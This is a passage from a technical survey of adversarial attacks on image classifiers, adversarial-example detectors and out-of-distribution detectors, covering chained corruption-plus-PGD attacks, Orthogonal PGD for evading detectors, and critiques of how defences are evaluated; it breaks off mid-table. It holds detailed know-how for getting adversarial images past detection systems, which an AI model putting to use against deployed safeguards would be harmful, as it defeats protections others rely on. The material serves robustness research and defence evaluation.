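Mao and colleagues introduce the idea by combining a spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the image, with FGSM, a single full-size gradient step. They report that FGSM after the spatial attack produced a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the same two attacks. They don't name the dataset, the classifier or the budget, or say whether they mean percentage points. The comparison also favors the sequence, because it both moves and perturbs the image, while the ensemble does only one or the other.

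The experiments with a pixel budget prevent a composed attack from gaining an advantage by changing the image more than a single attack could. After each step, the program measures the total change from the original image and clips or rescales that change if it exceeds the budget. Every result then lies in the same epsilon ball that a single attack would search, so any gain over the single attack must come from a better search.

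The gains from chaining attacks are small. On seven CIFAR-10 defences with a budget of 8/255, the sequence left accuracy 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points lower than an ensemble drawn from the same pool when each used 800 gradient computations. AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, came within 0.7 points of the sequence but needed 4,850 gradient computations. On two ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 4/255, the sequence beat AutoAttack by about 2 points. These figures don't isolate the effect of chaining, because Mao and colleagues also try the shorter sequences made by skipping steps and keep whatever succeeds.

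Mao and colleagues combined attacks, without an overall budget, against the two leading defences from a public contest, both of which tell birds from bicycles. The sequences could include 17 corruptions at the lowest severity, the spatial attack and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs instead of computing them. Each kind of attack alone left both classifiers with an accuracy of at least 99.5%, while the best sequences reduced it to 7.9% and 4.0%.

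One successful sequence added fog twice and then ran 100 steps of SPSA with a budget of 16/255. This is the corruption-then-PGD attack aimed at a classifier, except that SPSA estimates the gradients. Mao and colleagues conclude that the defences had overfitted to the individual attacks. The result shows that passing each test separately gave little protection against the sequence. But fog applied twice is thicker than any fog in the separate tests, and Mao and colleagues don't report accuracy for double fog without SPSA or for one layer of fog at a higher severity. Much of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from a larger change to the image.

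### Letting gradients set the corruption

The corruptions in that search are fixed programs. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, instead use gradients to choose how strongly to apply each change. Their attack has six components:

- hue, which may move anywhere on the colour wheel
- saturation, multiplied by a factor from 0.7 to 1.3
- brightness, raised or lowered by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1
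- contrast, multiplied by a factor from 0.7 to 1.3
- rotation by up to 10 degrees either way
- an L-infinity perturbation of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet

For each of the first five, the attacker has a single number $\delta$ to choose, from an interval $[a,b]$. The update is PGD applied to that number instead of to the pixels:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[a,b]}\Big(\delta^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta^t}\Big).$$

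Here $L$ is the classifier's loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The derivative is simple for brightness and contrast. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at pixel value $i$ of the altered image. Brightness adds the same $\delta$ to every pixel value, so its derivative is $\sum_i g_i$. Contrast multiplies each original value $x_i$ by $\delta$, so its derivative is $\sum_i x_i g_i$. Both sums leave out pixel values clipped at black or white. With ten steps, the step size for brightness is 0.05. If $\delta$ starts at 0.10 and the derivative stays positive, the next values are 0.15 and 0.20, and clipping then keeps $\delta$ at 0.20.

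The same approach works for fog or snow if the program that draws it is differentiable. The attack treats the random numbers that determine the shape of the clouds as variables and adjusts them to do the most harm. Hsiung and colleagues mention earlier work by Kang and colleagues, who attacked classifiers with fog, snow, JPEG compression and other changes and counted the worst result over all of them. Those attacks form an ensemble, since none starts from another's output.

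The table gives the percent accuracy of three CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture. The first was trained normally, the second adversarially with L-infinity PGD, and the third on composed attacks, using Hsiung and colleagues' method.

| Attack | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | Composed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 87.0 | 82.1 |
| Hue | 81.8 | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| Saturation | 94.0 | 84.8 | 80.8 |
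| Rotation | 88.1 | 79.5 | 78.0 |
| Brightness | 92.1 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Contrast | 93.7 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
| L-infinity PGD | 0.0 | 53.5 | 46.6 |
| First five in sequence | 44.2 | 21.3 | 66.6 |
| All six in sequence | 0.0 | 3.7 | 21.8 |

The L-infinity-trained classifier gets 53.5% of images right under PGD, but only 3.7% when the attacker can use all six components. It also does worse than the ordinary classifier against the five colour and rotation changes, which include no pixel-by-pixel perturbation. L-infinity training seems to have made the classifier more vulnerable to these changes.

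In these results, the drop in accuracy depends on the direction of the pixel change as well as its size. A brightness change of 0.2 moves pixel values by 51 levels, more than six times the PGD budget of 8 levels. Yet the brightness attack lowers the L-infinity-trained classifier's accuracy by 10 points, while PGD lowers it by 33.5.

In Hsiung and colleagues' tests, a shorter sequence of brightness, contrast and an L-infinity perturbation found errors that an ensemble of separate attacks would miss. Of the images that the L-infinity-trained classifier initially got right, brightness alone caused 11.7% to be misclassified, contrast alone 8.4% and AutoAttack 43.4%. Even if these groups had no images in common, an ensemble of the three would have caused errors on no more than 63.5%. The sequence caused errors on 78.0%, so at least 14.5% of these images were classified correctly under every separate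 attack but misclassified under the sequence.

This is good evidence that chaining attacks finds errors that separate attacks miss. But it doesn't show whether the attacker needed the combination or just a bigger change, since brightness and contrast together can move a pixel value further than either can alone. A fairer test would narrow the ranges for the sequence until its images looked about as altered as those from a single attack. Neither Mao and colleagues nor Hsiung and colleagues did this.

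The alterations may also change an image's true label. Hsiung and colleagues describe the altered images as natural-looking but report no check by human raters. Most objects remain recognisable after a 10-degree rotation, but allowing hue shifts across the full colour wheel is permissive, particularly for classes that people tell apart partly by colour.

### The effect of order

Six components can go in 720 different orders. Hsiung and colleagues make this choice differentiable too. They keep a table of weights $z_{ij}$, where $z_{ij}$ is the weight of component $j$ at position $i$ in the sequence, and every row and column adds up to 1. At each position they apply all the components and blend the results:

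$$x^i=\sum_j z_{ij}A_j(x^{i-1};\delta_j).$$

The program uses the blended image only to compute a gradient that shows which weights to raise. After each update, it rescales the rows and columns to restore their sums, converts the weights into a definite order, and runs the real attack in that order. It repeats this up to five times, stopping as soon as the attack succeeds.

Applying all six components in random order reduced the L-infinity-trained classifier's accuracy to 10.8%, compared with 3.7% in the scheduled order. The difference was statistically significant for every classifier over ten runs on CIFAR-10.

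A simpler experiment on ImageNet shows why order matters. Hsiung and colleagues paired each colour or rotation change with an L-infinity perturbation and tested both orders on a classifier trained against L-infinity perturbations. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that were misclassified after each attack order.

| Change | Change first, L-infinity second | L-infinity first, change second |
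|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| Saturation | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| Rotation | 60.6 | 52.5 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 50.9 |
| Contrast | 58.2 | 48.8 |

Putting the L-infinity perturbation last was better in every case. With brightness, the attacker can reach practically the same images in either order, because adding 0.1 to every pixel value and then a small perturbation gives the same picture as adding them in reverse, except where values clip at black or white. The gap of almost 6 points must therefore come mainly from the search rather than from a larger total change.

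A likely reason is that the L-infinity step can adjust every pixel value separately, while the brightness step adjusts only one number. Running the L-infinity step last lets the attacker fit the perturbation to the brightened image rather than to an image that is about to change. Lowering the contrast to 0.7 afterward would also shrink a perturbation of 4/255 to 2.8/255. Both points support running PGD after the corruption, as the stacked attack on detectors does.

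An attacker could also fix the order and optimise all the components at once, which should in principle work better because early steps can take later ones into account. Hsiung and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with all six components. It broke 72.0% of the L-infinity-trained classifier's initially correct images, compared with 95.8% when they optimised the components one after another. They suggest that the larger number of variables makes the problem harder to optimise. The results for the ordinary classifier support this, because joint optimisation broke 91.5% of its images, while PGD alone breaks all of them. Since the joint attack includes PGD, it must have missed perturbations that it could have found. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about how well joint optimisation could work.

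### Training against composed attacks

Hsiung and colleagues defend against these attacks with generalised adversarial training. They start with a classifier already trained against L-infinity perturbations and train it further on images altered by all six components. They found that training from scratch was unstable.

The method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.3% to 66.6% against the five colour and rotation changes, and from 3.7% to 21.8% against all six components. But the full sequence still made the new classifier misclassify 73.5% of the images it initially got right. The method also lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 82.1% on clean images and from 49.2% to 41.9% under AutoAttack.

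Some of the improvement didn't require the composed attack. In an experiment with a larger network, an L-infinity-trained classifier was 8.1% accurate against the five changes. Hsiung and colleagues then continued its adversarial training on images with random colour and rotation changes, without searching for harmful ones, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. The version of their method that uses random orders reached 67.8%, so random changes account for about two thirds of the gain. Against all six components, the three accuracies were 1.5%, 9.8% and 20.1%, so random changes account for a little under half of the gain.

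The test is also favourable to the classifier, because training and evaluation use the same six components over the same ranges. A classifier that resists these components may still fail on blur or fog, which the CIFAR-10 results above don't measure.

*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) presents a website where users can reorder the changes and watch a classifier's predictions, along with a leaderboard for composed attacks. The 2022 standings show how much the ranking depends on the choice of test. One CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 66.10% under AutoAttack but 4.88% against all six components. The classifier trained with Hsiung and colleagues' own method had 41.92% under AutoAttack and 21.70% against all six components, and it ranked first because the leaderboard sorts by accuracy against all six.

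Hsiung and colleagues also compared the rankings of the top ten models on RobustBench, an established leaderboard for classifiers, under AutoAttack and the six-component attack. The rank correlation was 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They conclude that evaluating only small pixel perturbations is biased and incomplete. The accuracy figures strongly support this, but the correlation adds little. With only ten models, it would have to reach about 0.65 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. It also covers only the top of the leaderboard, where the models' AutoAttack scores are so close that small differences can change the ranking.

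### Sequences that aren't stacks

Attacks can also run in sequence without building on one another. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik et al., 2021) presents a tool that searches for such sequences automatically. If the first attack succeeds on an image, the tool keeps that result. If not, the second attack starts from the original image. The sequence is an ensemble that saves time by skipping images on which an earlier attack has succeeded.

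The tool chooses attacks greedily, first finding the one that succeeds on the most images, then removing those images and finding the best attack for the rest. To save computation, it first tries 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter and retests them on more images, repeating this until one remains. Besides the attack and its settings, the search covers the loss function and changes to the copy of the network used to compute gradients, such as removing a layer that obscures the gradients.

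Every attack starts from the original image and respects the same budget, so the changes can't accumulate, and any advantage over AutoAttack must come from a better choice of attacks or from more computation. Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences, and for ten of them their tool left accuracy 3.0 to 50.8 points lower than AutoAttack did. For five leading classifiers with adversarial training, however, the difference was at most 0.08 points. Mao and colleagues' small gains on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. A cleverer combination of attacks improves little on standard ones when the classifier has no unusual mechanism to exploit and the attacker must stay in a fixed epsilon ball.

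The large gains depended on details such as which layers the attack removed and how long it ran. One defence combined JPEG compression with a layer that distorted the classifier's outputs and made its gradients unhelpful. AutoAttack reduced the defence's accuracy to 15.27%, and the new tool reduced it to 5.24%, mainly because the tool removed the distorting layer before computing gradients. On another defence, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 64.91%, and the tool's normal search reduced it to 63.56%. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack up to 30 seconds per image, accuracy fell to 17.70%, but the attack took 2,280 minutes instead of AutoAttack's 157. The extra time produced this gain, so a gain of that size doesn't require chaining attacks.

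Three of the 24 defences included a detector, and the largest gain of all came against one of them.

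## Adversarial-example detectors under joint and chained gradient attacks

An attack on an adversarial-example detector has to make the classifier mislabel an image and make the detector accept it. Researchers have mostly tried to do both with small perturbations inside a single pixel budget, sometimes by chaining several attacks, but without corrupting the image first.

### Why a weighted sum can fail

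When PGD attacks a classifier alone, clipping enforces the pixel budget and the gradient steps deal with the label. A detector adds a condition that clipping can't enforce, as Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The usual solution is to combine the two aims and minimise

$$L(z,t)+w\,S(z)$$

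over all images $z$ within the budget. Here $L(z,t)$ is the classifier's loss for a target class $t$, which falls as the classifier's answer gets closer to $t$. $S(z)$ is the detector's suspicion score, and $w$ is a weight.

The weight is hard to choose. If it is too low, the attack changes the label but the detector flags the image. If it is too high, the attack keeps making the image look less suspicious while the classifier still labels it correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call both outcomes perturbation waste, because the attack uses its perturbation budget on a condition it has already met. Kalita and Singh's attack on their own framework wasted perturbation this way at its largest weight, when most of the attacked images kept their correct labels. The right weight can also change during an attack, so in the worst case no single value works throughout.

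Take an invented image with only two pixel values, which the attacker may change by an L2 distance of up to 1. The classifier's loss falls fastest in the direction $u=(1,0)$ and the detector's score in the direction $v=(-0.6,0.8)$, each by 1 per unit of distance. The label changes once the classifier's loss has fallen by 0.7. The detector flags the image once its score has risen by 0.1. An attack on the weighted sum moves the full distance of 1 in the direction $u+wv$:

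| Weight | Change to the image | Classifier's loss | Detector's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.97, 0.23) | falls by 0.97 | rises by 0.40 | wrong label, flagged |
| 0.6 | (0.80, 0.60) | falls by 0.80 | unchanged | wrong label, accepted |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.89) | falls by 0.45 | falls by 0.45 | right label, accepted |

The attack works only with weights between about 0.52 and 0.72, so someone who tried only 0.25 and 1 would report that the system had resisted it.

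### Orthogonal PGD

Bryniarski and colleagues propose two attacks that don't need a weight to balance the classifier and detector losses. The first, selective PGD, uses one gradient at a time. It follows the classifier's gradient until the image is classified as the target class, then follows the detector's gradient, and switches back if the classification changes. This avoids wasting perturbation, but if the two gradients conflict, each step can undo part of the previous one.

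Orthogonal PGD also removes the conflict. It splits the classifier's gradient into a multiple of the detector's gradient and a remainder $d_L$ at right angles to it:

$$\nabla L=c\,\nabla S+d_L,\qquad d_L\cdot\nabla S=0.$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $\nabla S$ gives $c=\nabla L\cdot\nabla S/\|\nabla S\|^2$, so

$$d_L=\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla S}{\|\nabla S\|^2}\,\nabla S.$$

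A small step along $-d_L$ lowers the classifier's loss and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. Once the image has the target label, the attack swaps the roles and follows the part of the detector's gradient that is at right angles to the classifier's. (The formula printed in the paper has the subscripts of its projections the wrong way round. Read literally, it would only rescale each gradient.)

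In the two-pixel example, $u\cdot v=-0.6$ and $v$ has length 1, so the part of $u$ at right angles to $v$ is

$$u+0.6v=(0.64,\,0.48).$$

The dot product with $v$ is −0.384 + 0.384 = 0, so moving 0.875 in this direction lowers the classifier's loss by the required 0.7 without changing the detector's score. Moving 0.7 along $u$ would lower the loss just as much, but it would raise the detector's score by 0.42, and the detector would flag the image.

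This is the same direction as a weighted sum with a weight of 0.6. In general, Orthogonal PGD's step against the classifier is a weighted sum whose weight, $-\nabla L\cdot\nabla S/\|\nabla S\|^2$, is recomputed from the current gradients at every step. The weight is positive when the gradients conflict. When they agree, it is negative, and the attack gives up the progress against the detector that following the classifier gradient would also have made. The right angle is exact only for very small steps, because the gradients change as the image moves.

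Bryniarski and colleagues tested the attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The Honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training that attacks tend to reproduce. It flags images that cause similar activity inside the network.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise adversarial images from the activity of the classifier's dense layers.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a twin network that first applies a wavelet transform to the image.
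- The SPAM detector comes from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images, and measures how neighbouring pixels depend on one another.

The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent, with the detectors set to a 5% false-positive rate. An attack succeeds if the classifier outputs a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector accepts the image. The first three detectors use CIFAR-10, and the last uses ImageNet.

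| Detector | Original evaluation, budget 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13 | 83.0 | 37.4 | 100 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 100 |
| SPAM | 3 | not run | 98.8 | 100 |

A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6 levels out of 255. The developers of the Honeypot defence and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the altered images evaded their detectors. The SPAM result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector and replaced its final ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network.

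These results show that the four detectors were far weaker than their developers had claimed. They are weaker evidence for the orthogonal step itself, because the comparison is with each detector's original evaluation, and Bryniarski and colleagues don't report how a well-tuned weighted sum does against the same detectors. On Dense Layer Analysis with the smaller budget, selective PGD was more than twice as successful as Orthogonal PGD, so removing the conflict between the gradients isn't always best. Bryniarski and colleagues also discourage others from applying the attack blindly.

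### The case for simple attacks

Tramèr and colleagues warned against complicated joint losses in 2020. Their attacks on thirteen defences were consistently simpler than those the defences' own developers had tried. The researchers start with plain gradient descent and add a component only when the simpler attack fails, because each addition can introduce errors and makes it harder to find out why an attack failed.

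One of the thirteen defences has a separate detector for each class. If the classifier labels an image "truck", only the truck detector decides whether to accept it. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But raising the cat detector's score doesn't help if the classifier labels the image "truck". Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class, fooled the classifier into choosing it by a small margin, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a 5% false-positive rate, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

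Another defence accepts an image only if the classifier's prediction survives a little random noise and a gradient attack can change the label without too many steps. Its developers attacked it with a sum of four losses, only one of which had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a very confident adversarial example with 100 steps of PGD, then searched the straight line between it and the original image for a point that met both conditions. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defence detected none of the adversarial examples.

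A better objective can remove the need for a second loss. One detector measures how the classifier's outputs change when noise is added, and its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. It can detect PGD because PGD makes the classifier unusually confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimized their attack to match the outputs that the classifier gives on a clean image of another class. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught it only 17% of the time. Averaging the objective over random noise reduced the detection rate to zero.

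A serious argument against stacking is that a corruption search adds many new ways to make mistakes. For example, a tester who then projects onto the ball around the wrong image will get a plausible but meaningless number.

Tramèr and colleagues were looking for better ways to search a fixed set of images. Whatever loss it uses, PGD can't reach a foggy photograph outside its budget, but a corruption search can. On SVHN, the OOD detector ATOM largely withstood even a long plain PGD attack but failed when a corruption search came first, so testing it with only the simple attack would have been badly misleading. The corruption search and PGD can minimise the same loss, so combining them doesn't have to complicate it. A sensible tester would get plain, detector-aware PGD working before adding the corruption search.

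### When a failed search looks like robustness

An attack can fail because no harmful image exists within the budget or because the search didn't find it. Both give the same robust accuracy. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) describe six ways in which a gradient search goes wrong and a check for each:

| Problem | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program returns an error | Use an approximate derivative for the faulty component |
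| Noisy gradient | Tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random changes |
| Lost success | An earlier step succeeded, but the final image doesn't | Keep the best image from the whole run |
| Early stop | The loss is still falling at the end | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The image fools a simplified copy but not the full defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
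| Dead end | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

To check whether the search stopped too early, the tester records the lowest loss found so far at every step. If the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total fall, the search hasn't converged. Suppose the lowest loss falls from 2.00 to 0.56 after 30 steps and to 0.50 after 40. The last ten steps contributed 0.06 of a total fall of 1.50, or 4%, so the tester should run more steps.

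Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image even if an earlier one had worked, so a successful attack could be recorded as a failure. This mistake is especially serious when testing a detector, because an attack that alternates between fooling the classifier and evading the detector may do both at step 30 but only one by step 40.

The most revealing check is to run the attack with no limit on how much it can change the image. An attacker could then replace a photograph of a dog with a clean photograph of a truck, which the classifier would label "truck" and a good detector would accept. If the attack still fails, its search must be faulty.

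The original evaluations of both detectors that Pintor and colleagues re-examined failed this check. The first detector was one component of the two-test defence that Tramèr and colleagues had broken. Its original evaluation used 50 steps of a PGD variant that didn't normalise the gradient, so the steps could become too small to make progress. Even with an unlimited budget, the attack failed on 8 of 10 images. Normalising the gradient and doubling the number of steps reduced the measured robust accuracy from 77% to 1%.

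The second detector, Deep Neural Rejection, adds a class for suspicious images. Without a limit, the original attack failed on all ten images and sometimes got stuck in the rejection class. A longer attack that avoided that class reduced robust accuracy from 75% to 3%. Each of these accuracy figures comes from only 100 images, but the drops are far too large to be sampling error.

Automated attacks don't remove the problem. Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the first detector. Robust accuracy was 3% with one standard loss and 68% with another. Even if an attack passes all six checks, a stronger one may succeed. The checks also apply only to gradient searches, so in a stacked attack they would cover the PGD stage but would not detect a poor choice of corruption.

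### Better detectors

Defenders have responded by training detectors on the joint attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) presents RADAR, which retrains the detector but not the classifier. In each round, selective or orthogonal PGD generates images designed to fool both networks, and the detector learns to flag them. Lapid and colleagues report that this significantly improved detection of such attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet.

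Because the classifier doesn't change, it labels clean images as before, but the detector may wrongly reject more of them. If a detector was trained on selective and orthogonal PGD, resisting those attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting an attack it wasn't trained on.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) trains its detector only on clean images. The idea is that an adversarial perturbation grows abruptly at one or a few layers of the classifier, while a harmless change grows more evenly. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, at least one layer amplified the change beyond its normal range for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images with harmless changes such as a flip or a random crop.

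The detector doesn't have the original image to compare with, so it can't measure this growth directly and uses two substitute tests. In the first, small networks reconstruct the activity of earlier layers from the last layer, and large errors concentrated in a few layers are suspicious. The second applies slight, learned transformations to the image and checks whether the classifier's output changes a lot while its inner activity changes little. The final score combines the two tests.

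On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, the system had a robust accuracy (100% minus the joint success rate) of 33.7% under Orthogonal PGD. BEYOND, an earlier detector that relies on a large external model, had 13.8%. Three of the detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues had broken had 0%, as did the Honeypot defence, also called Trapdoor.

A plain weighted sum lowered robust accuracy further than Orthogonal PGD did, to 23.4%, 22.6% and 20.7% with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the detector's score. The two tests may have differed in other ways, since the Orthogonal PGD test followed the BEYOND paper's set-up, but the result shows that Orthogonal PGD isn't always the strongest attack. An attacker could also try all three weights on every image and keep any success, which would push robust accuracy below 20.7% unless the attack with a weight of 1 already succeeded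 on every image where the others did.

The gradients conflicted strongly. *A Few Large Shifts* reports a median cosine of −0.762 between the direction that causes misclassification and the one that lowers the reconstruction part of the score. At that cosine, an orthogonal step would keep $\sqrt{1-0.762^2}$, or about 65%, of the classifier gradient's length. Having to evade this detector therefore hinders the attacker, but clearly not enough to prevent most attacks.

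Pairing the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy under the weighted attack to about 93%. This figure combines attacks that the detector caught with attacks that left the label unchanged, and a poorly weighted attack would leave the label unchanged through perturbation waste. The paper also tests a gradient-free attack, under which robust accuracy was 97.6%. But that attack used only the classifier's output and didn't try to evade the detector, so it can't show whether the detector's gradients are misleading.

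The detector flagged too many harmless images when they differed too much from those used to set its threshold. In five such tests, setting a new threshold on images that differed in the same way brought false alarms back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. Resetting the threshold for fog would therefore remove any accidental protection a detector gets from flagging fog, so a stacked test should use the threshold the detector would have in fog.

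### Training a second network to check the first

The verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) present in *Learning to Verify* is a second classifier that starts as a copy of the first. If the first network labels an image $\hat y$, the suspicion score is

$$A(x)=1-\pi(\hat y\mid x),$$

where $\pi(\hat y\mid x)$ is the probability that the verifier gives to the same label. If the first network's answer is "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 4%, the score is 0.96. Each class has its own threshold, which aims to accept 95% of clean images with that label.

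Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the first network fixed and train the verifier on hard examples. For an image $x$ with true label $y$ and a wrong target label $r$, seven steps of PGD look for an image $u$ within 8/255 of $x$ that minimises

$$\ell(f(u),r)-\ell(g(u),y)+0.05\,G(u,r).$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f$ is the first network and $g$ is the verifier. The first term moves the first network's prediction towards the wrong label, and the second moves the verifier's prediction away from the true one. $G$ is small when the first network's internal activity resembles its activity on clean images of class $r$, a pattern that Vashagh and Razavi-Far call a signature. The verifier then learns to give $u$ its true label.

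The second term has the flaw that Tramèr and colleagues found in the attack on the class-by-class detectors. If the first network classifies an image as "truck", making the verifier classify it as "cat" doesn't get the image accepted. A loss that pushed the verifier towards "truck" might therefore produce harder training examples.

The table gives bypass rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. STL-10 is a collection of larger photographs in ten classes.

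| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| APGD, 8/255 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 51.2 |
| AutoAttack, then PGD, 8/255 | 57.1 | 56.0 | 51.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner style, L2 radius 3.0 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 37.6 |

The attacks all take the detector into account. At least 96.4% of them produced the target label, so an informed attacker with a budget of 8/255 gets past both networks in at least about half of attempts. The detector still does much better than the four simpler ones that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked in the same way, which had bypass rates of 98% to 100% on CIFAR-10.

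The improvement comes from training on attacks. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, omitting this training raised the bypass rate under PGD from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures didn't help detection. Removing them lowered the average bypass rate on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 51.1%, but also reduced the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

### What chaining can reach

The third attack in the table is a chained attack in which AutoAttack produces candidate images and 80 steps of detector-aware PGD refine them. On CIFAR-10 it did no better than PGD alone. The difference was 0.1 percentage points, far less than the standard deviation of about 3 points between training runs.

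As in Mao and colleagues' experiments with a pixel budget, running PGD after AutoAttack couldn't have enlarged the set of reachable images, because both attacks stay in the same ball around the original image. AutoAttack can only give PGD a better starting point.

If PGD had centred its ball on AutoAttack's result instead, the chain's total budget would have been 16/255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked that none of their final images exceeded the stated budget.

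The three attacks may agree closely because each found nearly every harmful image in the ball. They may also agree because they share a weakness, since the chain ends with the same kind of detector-aware PGD as the first attack, and APGD is closely related to PGD. Orthogonal PGD or an attack with a different loss would have been a more independent check, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't include one.

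The L2 attack searches a different set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a corner of the 8/255 ball, where every value has moved by the maximum, lies at an L2 distance of

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$$

from the original. The whole L-infinity ball therefore fits inside the L2 ball of radius 3.0, which also contains many images that the verifier never met in training. On those images it almost completely failed.

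The two budgets aren't equally strict, though. An L2 change of 3.0 spread evenly over 3,072 values moves each by almost 14 levels, while the other attacks can move a value by at most 8. The bypass rate of 95.6% shows that the verifier's protection doesn't extend to this larger set, but not how much of the failure comes from the set's different shape and how much from its size.

Under the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was still 64.5%, so attacked images tended to score as more suspicious than clean ones. But at a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught only 2.7% of the attacked images. Most of them must have scored just high enough to outrank typical clean images but too low to cross the detection threshold.

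On STL-10 the L2 attack was the weakest of the four, with a bypass rate of 37.6%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the pattern as dependent on the dataset, but image size could explain it. STL-10 photographs are 96 by 96 pixels, with 27,648 values each, nine times as many as CIFAR-10 images. If the networks process them at full size, a corner of the 8/255 ball lies 5.2 from the original, well outside the L2 ball, which has the same radius as on CIFAR-10, 3.0. That radius allows an even change of only 4.6 levels per value on STL-10, and it would have to be 9.0 to allow the same even change as on CIFAR-10. The lower bypass rate is therefore not evidence that the verifier copes better with L2 attacks on larger images.

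## Out-of-distribution detectors under corruption and attack

An attacker can make an out-of-distribution detector fail in two ways. Making an unfamiliar image look familiar gets it past the detector, so a house number is labeled "truck" without a warning. Making a familiar image look unfamiliar causes a false alarm, which an attacker can use to disrupt the system. Neither attack has to change the classifier's label. Corrupting the image first adds a complication, because thick enough fog may make a familiar image unfamiliar.

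### Two directions of attack

Many OOD detectors score how familiar an image looks and flag it if the score is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score, the classifier's highest class probability, works this way. The classifier gives each class $j$ a number $z_j$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a dog the logits 4, 1 and 1. An apple belongs to none of the classes, and the classifier gives a photograph of one the logits 2, 1 and 1. The highest probabilities are 0.91 for the dog and 0.58 for the apple, so a detector with a threshold of 0.75 accepts the dog and flags the apple.

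The attacker can raise the apple's highest probability, $p_1$, by following the gradient of $\log p_1$. This gradient is $1-p_1$ for the first logit and $-p_j$ for each of the others, or (0.42, −0.21, −0.21) for the apple. Suppose the pixel budget is large enough to raise the first logit by 1 and lower the others by 0.5. The apple's logits become 3, 0.5 and 0.5, its score rises to 0.86, and the detector accepts it. The opposite change makes the dog's logits 3, 1.5 and 1.5, which lowers its score to 0.69, so the detector flags it. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, call the attack on unfamiliar images PGD-max and the attack on familiar images PGD-min.

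Both attacks succeed here, but neither would change the AUROC, because the dog still ranks above the apple. The attacked apple scores 0.86, below the original dog's 0.91, and the attacked dog scores 0.69, above the original apple's 0.58. The order reverses only if the attacker changes both images. An AUROC for an attacked OOD detector therefore means little without a statement of which images the attacker changed.

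### When a flag is the right answer

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition under which an allowed perturbation can't change whether an image is familiar. This assumption is reasonable for a perturbation of 8/255, which people can barely see, but not for every corruption.

Researchers disagree about whether corrupted images of known classes count as familiar, and the choice of rule can reverse a result. Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, tested a monitor for image classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and counted all of them as OOD. At the highest severity of fog, the monitor flagged 15.3% of the images. The other 84.7% were misses under this rule, but they would be correct decisions under the rule of Yang and colleagues, who treat corrupted images of known classes as familiar. At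 the highest severity of contrast corruption, the monitor flagged 76.2%, which is its best result on corrupted images under the first rule and its worst under the second.

In a stacked attack, the rule also determines what the attacker is trying to do:

| Image after corruption | Correct response | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
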